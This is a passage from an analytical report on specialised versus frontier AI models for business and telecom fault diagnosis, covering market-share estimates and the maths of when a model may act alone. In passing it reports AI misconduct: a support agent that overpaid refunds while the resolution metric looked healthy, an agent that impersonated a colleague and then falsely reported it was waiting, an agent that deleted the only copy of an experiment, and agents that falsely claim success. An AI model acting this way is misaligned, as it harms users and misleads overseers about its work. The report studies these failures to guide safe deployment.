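Calix, which sells equipment and software to broadband providers, comes closest to technical troubleshooting, but most of its work in this area is still planned. Mills (2026), in *Bigger AI models aren't always better*, reports that the company has released an open-weight Communications Language Model for security analysis, network troubleshooting and customer support. In 2027 it intends to introduce "Calix Gems", specialised models for narrower network tasks. Mills gives no figures for how many providers use the released model or how many faults it diagnoses.

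Shane Eleniak, Calix's chief product officer, compares choosing between general-purpose and specialised models to hiring a mechanic. A company can employ an able generalist with a shelf of manuals or someone trained to repair its particular machine. He argues that many faults show up in the data from one place, such as the router in a customer's home, so a small model running nearby could diagnose them without sending all the data to a central system. Calix also plans to connect the models to agents that can act, but Eleniak wants a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse or materially changes a customer's service.

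His argument is plausible for a router with a weak Wi-Fi signal, but much less convincing for faults like the top-up outage, where the visible errors were in one service and the cause was in another. A model with data from only one part of the network would be likely to attribute the fault to something in that part. Calix seems to expect this, since Eleniak predicts a mix of central and local models.

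### Products that kept the general-purpose model

Hebbia's Matrix software is a specialised product that does demanding work with general-purpose models. It reads the documents behind financial deals, including credit agreements with side letters and amendments that run to hundreds of pages each. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Matrix uses Claude to extract the terms of a loan, and reports that each new generation of models has widened the range of work Matrix can do. Hebbia gets these improvements without retraining anything. However, Anthropic is advertising its own models, and its account doesn't test Hebbia against a specialised model.

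Fin resolved 23% of cases when it launched in 2023 and an average of 67% by March 2026. A GPT or Claude model wrote the answers for almost all of that period. Better general-purpose models, better retrieval and Intercom's smaller specialised models for side tasks raised the rate by about 44 points, and switching to Apex added about two more points over the best frontier models of the day. AWS, which sells access to Claude, reports that customers of the Claude version averaged 56% within 30 days of starting. Anthropic, one of Fin's largest customers at the time, used it for its own customer support.

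A company starting from nothing would therefore probably do best to follow Intercom by first building the product on a frontier model, then collecting cases, and then replacing the parts that have become expensive.

### What the successful cases have in common

All of these companies work at large scale or on very repetitive tasks. Fin resolves 2 million cases a week, or about 8.7 million a month, which is more than 400 times the 20,000 monthly faults at the telephone company's desk in the earlier example. Thomson serves far fewer customers, but Tabular Analysis asks the same questions of thousands of documents, so a small saving on each answer adds up. Backbase's banking model also answers routine customer queries.

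They also have a way to tell whether an answer was good. Intercom can see whether a customer's problem was resolved. Thomson Reuters chose Tabular Analysis partly because it could measure accuracy there against a clear standard, and C3 could run coding tests. Training on such signals can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Mills describes an online shop whose resolution rate looked healthy, although some customers who had agreed to a 20% refund were receiving 25%. Conviva, the analytics company that found the problem by checking 75,000 conversations, estimated that the shop overpaid more than 10,000 refunds a year. A model rewarded only for resolved cases could easily learn to overpay refunds.

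The companies got their private data from different places. Fin trains on customers' past conversations after removing identifying details, and excludes some customers, including those whose data it hosts in Europe or Australia. Thomson Reuters doesn't train on customer data, and relied on its own archive and experts. C3 used its own code and documentation. Each company held its material before it decided to train a model, and the material would have been expensive for a competitor to copy.

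A telephone company has some of this in its old fault tickets, but few operators have Fin's volume or a team of 30 to 60 AI specialists. A supplier such as Calix can combine cases from many operators, if their contracts allow it, and spread the cost among them. So the first widely used specialised models for network faults will probably come from equipment and software suppliers.

The models in the largest of these cases are also much bigger than those in the telecom tests. Apex has hundreds of billions of weights and Thomson started from a model with 397 billion, whereas the smallest TeleLogs models had 1.5 billion. Working products do use small specialised models, but mostly for supporting jobs, such as Fin's 14B summariser, or narrow ones, such as Cisco's 8B security model. Intercom's successful replacement is therefore weak evidence that a 7B model could take over a repair desk.

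### The attempts that nobody publishes

Companies have little reason to announce that they spent a year training a specialised model and then went back to a general-purpose one such as Claude. The announcement would embarrass the team, help competitors and bring in no sales. Firms that sell training tools publish their customers' successes because these help sell the tools, and a project that ends quietly leaves no product for journalists to notice.

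Some successful projects included failures. For the Bridgewater model, Su and colleagues first bought examples labelled by non-experts, and models trained on them performed poorly. Thomson Reuters' early LoRA models and Intercom's summariser that learned to produce no output are similar cases. All three companies had the money and staff to try again. Companies that stopped after the first attempt are mostly missing from the record, and nobody seems to have counted them.

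Published accounts can greatly overstate how often specialised models succeed if companies that succeed are more likely to publish. Suppose 100 companies train a specialised model and 30 succeed. If 20 of the successes and one of the 70 failures publish an account, the success rate among published accounts is 95%, although the real rate is 30%.

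## How much of business use do specialised models hold today?

Nobody measures this share directly. The best records come from gateways, services that pass a company's requests on to many different models. A gateway logs the model's name, the tokens and the price, but normally not whether anyone trained the model further for one field. Tuned models that companies run on their own machines never appear in these records. Companies that buy finished software often don't know which model it uses. Many companies that use Fin, for example, probably don't know that they rely on a specialised model.

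The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of the share of use that goes to open-weight models, surveys about fine-tuning, claims by companies that host tuned models, and counts of firms that use AI at all. A forecaster's answer can be 4% or 95%, depending on which of these they pick.

### The open-weight share

Analysts most often quote the open-weight share of business use, because developers build most specialised models on open weights and a gateway can recognise an open-weight model by its name.

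The longest series comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture investor that surveys companies about their use of AI. BigDATAwire reported that Menlo's mid-2025 survey found open-weight models had slipped from 19% of use to 13% in six months. By the end of that year they were at 11%. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, they are back at 19%. Open models improved greatly over those two years, but their share of use is back where it started, and they still account for only 4% of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which has 55% of business spending on direct access to models in the same report, so Menlo has some interest in closed models looking strong.

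Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing company data, publishes an index of the traffic through its gateway. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the index covers more than 10,000 organisations, and that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. The index counts only tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts, and Databricks earns money from hosting open-weight models.

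The growth has stopped for now. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that the share reached about 33% in September and then settled near 31%, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. We would expect this if customers had been choosing open models mainly because they were cheap, though the timing doesn't prove that the price cuts caused the plateau.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has seen much faster growth. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives 62% for August 22, a record at the time, and warns against treating one gateway as the market. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending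 for August as a whole. By October the share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

| Source | Whose use it covers | Date | Share of use | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Companies in general | Autumn 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks | Its own gateway customers | Early November 2026 | 31% | Not published on the same basis |
| Vercel | Developers of web applications | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
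| OpenRouter | Developers choosing among hundreds of models | Week of November 9, 2026 | 73% | A little over a quarter |

The last row comes from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), where the share was 31% a year earlier.

The order of the rows makes sense. OpenRouter exists so that developers can switch models, and switching on Vercel's gateway takes a change to one line of code, so their customers are the first to move when a cheaper model appears. Neither source covers a bank or telephone company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or through its usual cloud supplier. Vercel's traffic also includes a lot of non-professional work. Business-to-business uses made up only 46% of its June tokens, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer behind most of the open-weight growth, gained chiefly in consumer products such as personal assistants. The top rows are the better guide to narrow professional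 tasks, even though Menlo is an interested party.

### Why an open-weight share is only an upper clue

A company can use an open-weight model exactly as its maker released it, and most of the traffic above probably comes from such unmodified models. Vercel's figures almost certainly do, because its reports on June and July calculated the open-weight token share by counting only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese developers that serve their own models on the gateway. The share would include an unmodified DeepSeek model used to plan a holiday, but not a Qwen model that a telephone company had tuned on its fault tickets and reached through Vercel.

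The recent growth in open-weight models' share of spending has also come mainly from general-purpose models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of that growth in July, because of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Both are large models for long tasks with tools, and they compete directly with Claude and GPT.

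Databricks sorts traffic by model family instead, and counts anything from GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS or Gemma as open-weight. A customer's own tuned Llama may therefore be in the 31%, but the index doesn't list it separately. Databricks' coding tests suggest why a customer might choose an open model without planning to tune it. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each passed 93.1% of the tasks, against 89.1% for both GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus cost $1.62 per task and Luna $0.05, so some closed models are now cheap too.

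The open-weight share also leaves out some specialised models. A version of GPT-4.1 that a customer has fine-tuned through OpenAI counts as closed, as would a specialised model whose maker keeps the weights private. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is reportedly built only for classification. According to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, the share of teams that used it within 24 hours was more than double that of any other recent model on its first day. Teams that try a model once may not move work to it, but Jev's launch suggests that a specialised model can spread quickly when customers don't have to train it themselves.

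The open-weight share probably includes most specialised models, along with a much larger amount of ordinary use. It is therefore a rough upper limit on the share held by specialised models, and it may rise for reasons unrelated to them.

The number of models built on open weights doesn't show how much businesses use specialised models. Constellation Research cites a count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these are quantizations, which are compressed copies with no added specialist knowledge.

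### Nine per cent or ninety-five

Only two published figures deal with tuned models themselves. Menlo's 2024 survey of 600 IT decision-makers found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they had in production, while 51% used retrieval. The survey counted models, not how much work they did, and it came before open-weight reasoning models made reinforcement fine-tuning practical for ordinary companies.

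The other figure comes from Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models and sells the tools to tune them. Fireworks claims that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, a figure Constellation Research repeats. Fireworks also handles a lot of traffic. It reports serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or 280 trillion a week, compared with OpenRouter's 250 trillion in the last full week of November.

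Fireworks' customers are more likely than most businesses to use specialised models, however, so measuring specialisation there overstates how common it is. A company that wants an unmodified DeepSeek model can choose among dozens of hosts and will often take the cheapest. A company with its own tuned weights needs a host that will accept them, and Fireworks built its business on doing that. The claim also doesn't distinguish a light LoRA add-on from a model like Fin Apex, and a few very large customers could account for most of the tokens.

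Fireworks' traffic can still change the total considerably. If none of OpenRouter's 250 trillion weekly tokens went to specialised models, but 95% of Fireworks' 280 trillion did, the specialised share across the two platforms would be 50%. Adding the tokens that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly would greatly reduce that share, but nobody outside those companies knows how many of those tokens come from businesses. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) reports that Together AI, another host, argues that open weights cost less, give users more control and don't require them to hand private data to a closed model's owner. Together's traffic grew from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months, but it has published no comparable split between tuned and unmodified models.

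Surveys of buyers increasingly miss specialised models because companies build less of their own software. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers and found that companies bought ready-made products for 76% of their AI uses, up from 53% in 2024, and built their own for the rest. Buyers can report which products they use, but the supplier chooses the model and can replace it overnight, as Intercom did.

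Fewer companies will therefore train a model themselves, but when a supplier switches to a specialised model, all of its customers switch too. Established suppliers receive 91% of AI spending in software for IT departments, according to Menlo's 2026 report, so a few of these suppliers could decide how quickly specialised models reach IT troubleshooting.

### How many firms use AI at all

Figures for the number of firms using AI vary just as widely. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 9.7% of American firms were using AI in early August 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an organisational adoption figure of 88%. Both can be right because the surveys behind such figures define use differently and sample different firms. The Census Bureau asked at the time whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two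 weeks, and its sample includes very small businesses. Surveys with results near 90% mostly reach larger organisations and accept use in any part of the business, so a firm counts even if only one team uses AI to draft emails.

In April 2026, 34.4% of businesses were paying Anthropic and 32.3% were paying OpenAI, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. The figures come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and can see what its customers pay for. Rates are higher among very large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for the venture investor a16z and found that 78% were running OpenAI's models in production and 44% were running Anthropic's.

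None of these figures separates specialised models from other models, but they help in judging claims about adoption. If someone forecasts that half of all companies will use specialised models, it matters whether "all companies" means the Census Bureau's population or a16z's. In the Census Bureau's population, five times as many firms would have to use specialised models as used any AI in August 2025.

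Estimates of open-weight model use depend heavily on what is counted. Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running one in production in June 2026, while Tunguz's 2025 survey of technical teams found that 70% used open-source models in some capacity. The survey's respondents build AI products, and "in some capacity" includes a single experiment. How committed customers appear to be to one provider also depends on the counting method. Databricks found that the share of companies that had used only one model provider fell from 64% in July to 28% by November 2. But it counts every provider a company has tried since July 20, even once, so the share was almost bound to fall.

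There is even less evidence for technical support, IT operations and maintenance. Menlo puts business spending on AI applications at $77.3 billion, including $59 billion on coding tools and chatbots. The remaining $18.3 billion covers everything else, including healthcare, law, customer service and IT. Troubleshooting is part of that remainder, but none of these sources reports its share. Engineers also diagnose faults with general coding agents such as Codex, and that spending would be counted under coding.

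### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI's closure of its self-serve fine-tuning service, probably the best-known one for a closed model, bears directly on specialised models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists what the company is retiring, gives most of the dates.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
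| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not run a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train one |
| October 23, 2026 | Retirement date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and of two older models |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4.1 retires, and its tuned versions with it |

A tuned model lasts only as long as its base model, so a customer who tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would have eight days to use the result. GPT-4.1 nano came out in April 2025, so even a customer who tuned it at once would have had about 18 months. OpenAI suggests ordinary models as replacements, GPT-5.5 for a tuned GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 mini for a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers can't download the tuned weights and run them elsewhere, so a telephone company in this position would have to start again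 with one of OpenAI's general-purpose models or another supplier. OpenAI is also closing the platform where customers built tests for their models on November 30, 2026, and points them to a separate tool.

OpenAI attributes the closure to prompting having become cheaper and faster, which would make it evidence that specialised models are losing ground. Cawley (2026) also reports, in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, that Vercel's customers now change models so quickly that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Collecting examples, training and testing can easily take that long, leaving a company with an improved version of a model that most others have stopped using. The July 2 rule also hints at weak demand, since OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed a separate cut-off for organisations that had stopped running their tuned models unless there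 were a fair number of them.

The opposite reading is that tuning is moving to services that give customers more control. While OpenAI was winding down its service, other companies were opening theirs. In October 2025 Thinking Machines launched Tinker, which lets customers write their own training procedure for an open-weight model, run it on Thinking Machines' computers, and take the tuned weights away with them. Bridgewater built its document filter with Tinker. In December 2025 Amazon announced Nova Forge, which gives customers access to its Nova models at intermediate stages of training, so they can mix in their own data before the model is finished. The resulting model runs on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon is betting that big companies will accept being tied to a supplier in return for deeper specialisation than OpenAI offered. Fireworks' traffic also supports this reading, if its 95% figure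 is roughly right.

OpenAI's choice of models supports this second view to some extent. The tuned versions on its retirement list are all based on GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini or older models, and none on GPT-5 or later. By 2026 customers would have been paying to tune models well behind the ones OpenAI sold untuned, while Qwen and other open-weight families offered newer models to start from. Demand for OpenAI's tuning service could collapse for this reason even if demand for specialised models was growing. Training and serving thousands of private versions also takes staff and computers that OpenAI may have preferred to use elsewhere.

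The two explanations differ on what the departing customers did next. Specialised models lost users if most of these customers went back to prompting a general-purpose model, but not if they moved to Tinker, Fireworks or their own machines. OpenAI hasn't published how many tuned models were running before May, and no rival has published how many customers came from OpenAI.

Customers with small projects, such as a fixed output format, probably stopped tuning, since instructions worked as well. Those with large volumes or unwritten knowledge had good reason to move to open weights, and probably did. If so, the closure reduced the number of organisations with a tuned model much more than the amount of work that tuned models do.

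### A bounded estimate

The most useful measure is specialised models' share of what businesses pay outside suppliers to run models. It leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, and nobody can count those companies.

Fireworks' traffic gives a rough lower estimate of specialised models' share of business spending. If 95% of its 40 trillion daily tokens go to specialised models, that is 38 trillion a day. At $0.12 per million tokens, the average cost of OpenRouter's agent traffic in November, those tokens would be worth about $4.6 million a day, or $1.7 billion a year. Menlo puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, including $77 billion for applications. Most of the other $100 billion or so is presumably for models, and Fireworks' specialised traffic alone would be nearly 2% of it. Fireworks' claim may be too high and its real prices may be lower, so 1% is a safer minimum.

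The estimated ceiling for specialised models is 5% of spending. This counts all of Menlo's 4% for open-weight models as spending on specialised ones, which is certainly too high, and adds one percentage point for tuned versions of closed models. Menlo's figure is the weakest part of this estimate. If open-weight models took 8% of spending, the ceiling would be about 9%.

By Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19% of use and 4% of spending, which implies that they cost about 18% as much per unit of use as closed models. The table applies the same ratio to specialised models to convert their share of spending into a share of tokens.

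| | Share of spending | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Best guess | 2% | 10% |
| High | 5% | 23% |

Specialised models probably handle about a tenth of the tokens that businesses buy and account for about a fiftieth of the spending. The token share is less certain than the spending share because it depends on a price ratio taken from all open-weight models. In technical troubleshooting, their share of tokens is probably below a tenth, since the published work there is still mostly tests and plans.

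## Why is a good test score not enough to let a model diagnose on its own?

If a model scores 90% on a test and does as well at work, a fault desk that uses it on 20,000 faults a month can expect about 2,000 wrong diagnoses. The score doesn't show which diagnoses will be wrong or how serious the errors will be. It also usually comes from cases that all contain a fault, in a format the model has seen before, with the evidence already collected, and these conditions change in real work.

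### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of an investigation right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the diagnosis. Its chance of getting through N steps is then p multiplied by itself N times. At 98% per step, an investigation of 30 steps succeeds

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

of the time. To reach 90% over the same 30 steps, the model would need to be right 99.65% of the time, which means making less than a fifth as many mistakes.

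The formula wrongly assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and biology. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. At that rate of recovery, the 55% above would rise to about 68%. But a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, and in 38.5% of the runs the agent never detected its mistake.

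Measured success rates don't follow the formula closely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on tasks about four times as long. For a model with the average short-task score, the formula predicts 34% on the long tasks. One model, Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted (22.2% against 33.0%), but the group as a whole did better. Even so, the formula is a good reason to distrust long investigations.

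Many agents fail even though they already have evidence of their error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate because Claude did the labelling. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

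A separate checker can help. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4B model, Scout, on agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Scout found that mistake more often than frontier models, which found it in fewer than a third of runs. When Scout picked the best of several attempts by the same agent, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a programming test. Because Scout is a small specialised model, these results suggest that such models may be better suited to checking frontier agents than to replacing them.

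A telephone company could use the same method for diagnosis, because reading logs doesn't change the network and an agent can investigate five times. But the company can't try five repairs on a live network and keep the best. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

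### Rare faults and false alarms

Every case in TeleLogs contains a real fault, so a score on it can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm. This matters a lot if the model watches a stream of alerts, most of which are harmless. Suppose 2% of 10,000 alerts are real faults, and the model flags 95% of the real faults (its sensitivity) and correctly dismisses 90% of the harmless alerts (its specificity). It would catch 190 real faults but also raise 980 false alarms, so only about 16% of the alerts it flagged would be real faults.

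| | Real faults | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| The model raises an alarm | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| The model dismisses the alert | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |

Only 190 of the 1,170 alarms (about 16%) are real. Making the model more sensitive barely helps, since catching all 200 faults would raise that share to only 17%. Cutting false alarms from 10% of harmless alerts to 1% would raise it to 66%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins.

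Strong language models can also raise mostly false alarms when the errors they look for are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether they can spot false references in academic papers. If 2% of references were false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's warnings would be right. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek V3.2 caught at least 89% of the false references, but they also flagged so many good ones that fewer than 3% of their warnings would be right at that rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

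The best remedy is a second test that relies on different evidence. If the company follows each alarm with an independent test that has the same error rates, about 181 real faults and 98 harmless alerts remain, so 65% of the remaining alarms are right. About ten more faults are missed. The second test must be independent because two models trained on the same old tickets will tend to make the same mistakes. Trying to connect to the suspect machine is an independent test because it doesn't use the tickets.

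A company can also use a weak detector to decide what people should review first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for customer-service agents that wrongly report success. It flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations and caught 72% of these cases, although half of its flags were false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same job, caught 13%. The detector used decision trees on word counts, with no language model.

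### When should a model act alone?

Let p be the probability that the model's diagnosis is right, W the cost of a wrong repair and H the cost of having a person diagnose the fault. If the model acts alone, the expected cost of its mistakes is (1 − p) × W. Asking a person costs H. The model should therefore act only if

(1 − p) × W < H, or p > 1 − H/W

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the model's confidence is accurate. The table applies the threshold to some repairs with invented costs, assuming a human diagnosis costs $100.

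| Repair | Cost if wrong (W) | Probability needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one customer's router | $200 | 50% |
| Send a technician to a customer's home | $500 | 80% |
| Change the settings of one mobile antenna | $1,000 | 90% |
| Restart a billing service | $5,000 | 98% |
| Change the settings of a central router | $100,000 | 99.9% |

The table also gives a rough order in which companies could automate these tasks. A hard diagnosis with a cheap repair may come before an easy diagnosis with an expensive one. Companies can also automate a task sooner by making mistakes less expensive, without improving the model. If software automatically reverses a bad restart of the billing service, cutting the cost of a mistake from $5,000 to $500, the model needs to be right only 80% of the time instead of 98%.

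The rule assumes the person is always right. If people misdiagnose a share e of faults, asking them costs H + eW on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − H/W. With a 5% human error rate, the threshold for letting the model restart the billing service would be 93%. ABB's experts disagreed so often about old robot faults that the human error rate at a real repair desk may well be higher than 5%.

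Overconfidence is expensive under this rule. If a model reports 98% confidence in restarts that it gets right 90% of the time, the company expects its mistakes to cost $100 per restart, the same as asking a person, but they actually cost $500.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. On average, the models were right 75–80% of the time, but their behaviour implied that they estimated their own accuracy at 76% to 97%. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. The accuracy threshold above which they acted instead of asking also varied widely, even within one family of models, from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano. A company that swaps one for the other to save money would also change which cases reach its staff, probably without realising it.

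Telling a model the cost of a mistake helped if the model was also allowed to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. A 9B Qwen model fine-tuned on worked cost calculations got nearly every decision right, including decisions about films, a subject that was not in its training. But each question in these tests stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the tuned model made up its own and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the cost calculation, but it still needed someone to supply the likely accuracy.

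### Confidence and guessing

A useful confidence figure has to match the model's record, so that diagnoses given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time (calibration). It also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination). A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a company choose which diagnoses to check.

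Calibration has improved more reliably than discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Their discrimination improved on a customer-service test but not on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. The models also often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another attempt at the same, unchanged task.

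Models become overconfident partly because of how developers score them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Huawei's reinforcement fine-tuning on TeleLogs had the same weakness, since a random guess among the eight possible causes scores 0.125 on average and declining to answer scores zero.

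A test can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses c points and a refusal scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 90% for a penalty of 9 points and 98% for a penalty of 49. The company can therefore set the penalty from the same costs it uses to decide when the model may act alone.

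Fine-tuning can distort a model's confidence even if it improves accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Ordinary fine-tuning on one task raised the score by 14.7 points, and a method designed to disturb the model less still raised it by 9.1. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change considerably after a single pass through the training data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are worse calibrated than the raw models they came from. Any threshold for letting a model act alone therefore needs to be measured again after each round of training.

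Training can also improve a model's confidence estimates, if that is its purpose. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1-mini to state how sure it was. Both calibration and discrimination improved, including on medical and legal questions not used in the training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Backbase's banking model

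The banking software company Backbase tried to train a model to refuse when it lacked evidence. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on 98,648 examples of questions answered from retrieved documents. In 17,795 of these, the documents were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, and the correct response was "I don't know". The team tried different shares of such examples and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the model refused too many questions it could have answered.

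The order of training also mattered. When the model learned from all the examples at once, it refused 46.5% of test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were right. When it learned first from general financial material and then from banking conversations, it refused 13.2%, and 56% of those refusals were right. The team then compared its final model with two others on 258 questions from three financial institutions.

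| | FinRAG-12B | Gemma 3 12B, untuned | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, graded by a model (1–10) | 6.21 | 5.70 | 5.72 |
| Quality of citations (0–100) | 73.1 | 80.2 | 70.8 |
| Correct and complete answering (F1, maximum 1) | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.900 |
| Questions refused | 12.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% |

Katerenchuk and colleagues describe a 12% refusal rate as a balance between the base model's too few refusals and GPT-4.1's too many. Judging that balance also requires knowing what share of the refusals were right. In the staged version that refused 13.2%, about 15 of the 34 refusals were mistakes. The untuned Gemma also beat the specialised model on citations and on the combined measure of correct and complete answers, so the clearest gain from tuning was in graded answer quality.

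The company then compared models on real customers' questions at a large American credit union between May and December 2025. In the sample, the old model answered 1,044 queries and the new one answered 2,253. The share resolved without a human rose from 77.4% to 84.5%, an increase that chance alone is very unlikely to explain. Customer satisfaction rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance.

The 7.1-point lead is over Backbase's own earlier model, though Bacudo presents it as a lead over GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 answered only test questions and never served these customers. Backbase's announcement (2026) reports the two comparisons separately. The live result is therefore evidence that one specialised model beat an older one, but it doesn't show whether either could replace a frontier model in a bank.

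Backbase, which ran the comparison, also sells the model. Katerenchuk and colleagues don't say they assigned customers to the two models at random, so a change in what customers asked over the seven months could account for part of the gain. A query also counts as resolved if a customer accepts a confident wrong answer and leaves. Still, the computing for training cost only about $1,800, and the model costs about a tenth of a cent per query, against two to five cents for GPT-4.1.

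A fault-finding model could learn to refuse in the same way, by training on old cases with the decisive log removed. The company could also require each diagnosis to quote the log lines that support it, and have a simple program confirm that those lines exist. This check would catch invented evidence, which was among the most common errors in the University of Waterloo's study of simulated faults, but it would miss cases where the model misread a real line.

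### When the screens or the network change

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support system at T-Tech that does part of the work alone and hands the rest to staff. A 7B Qwen model was first trained on recordings of how staff worked. It then suggested actions, which staff accepted or corrected. A second model was trained on those decisions to score each suggestion. The system now carries out important actions only when the score is above a threshold, and passes the others to a person.

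T-Tech ran a week-long trial on its own standardised screens, with about 15,500 customers in each group. The system completed 45% of sessions by itself. Staff time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 seconds to 139, and a blind review found no significant change in quality. If the automated sessions took no staff time, the others took roughly 250 seconds each, slightly more than the old average, presumably because the system handled the easier cases.

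Borovkov and colleagues also use software that checks every day for buttons and fields the model has never seen. Each type of customer problem has its own pair of models, and if quality drops for one type, only that type goes back to suggested actions. The team then retrains on recent sessions and sets the threshold again. Problem types with few past cases stay at the suggestion stage until there are enough examples. At a telephone company, this would apply to most of the rare faults, so people would keep diagnosing them long after the common ones were automated.

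General-purpose models handle changes of format fairly well. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed and reordered the fields that agents' tools returned and changed date formats, most models did almost as well as before. Rewording the instructions hurt many of them more. Specialised models may be more fragile, since every model in the telecom competition lost more than 36 points on private data with a different structure and different faults.

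New equipment creates a problem that reformatting tests don't cover. A specialised model may have learned from old cases how many handovers between cells are too many. If new antennas make frequent handovers normal, the model will wrongly diagnose them as the cause of slow connections. An engineer could correct the threshold in a general-purpose model's instructions, but the specialised model's threshold is stored in its weights. The unwritten knowledge that gave the specialised model an advantage is therefore also the hardest part to update. Until the next training round, the safest remedy is to withdraw its permission to act on the new equipment.

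### What fine-tuning can damage

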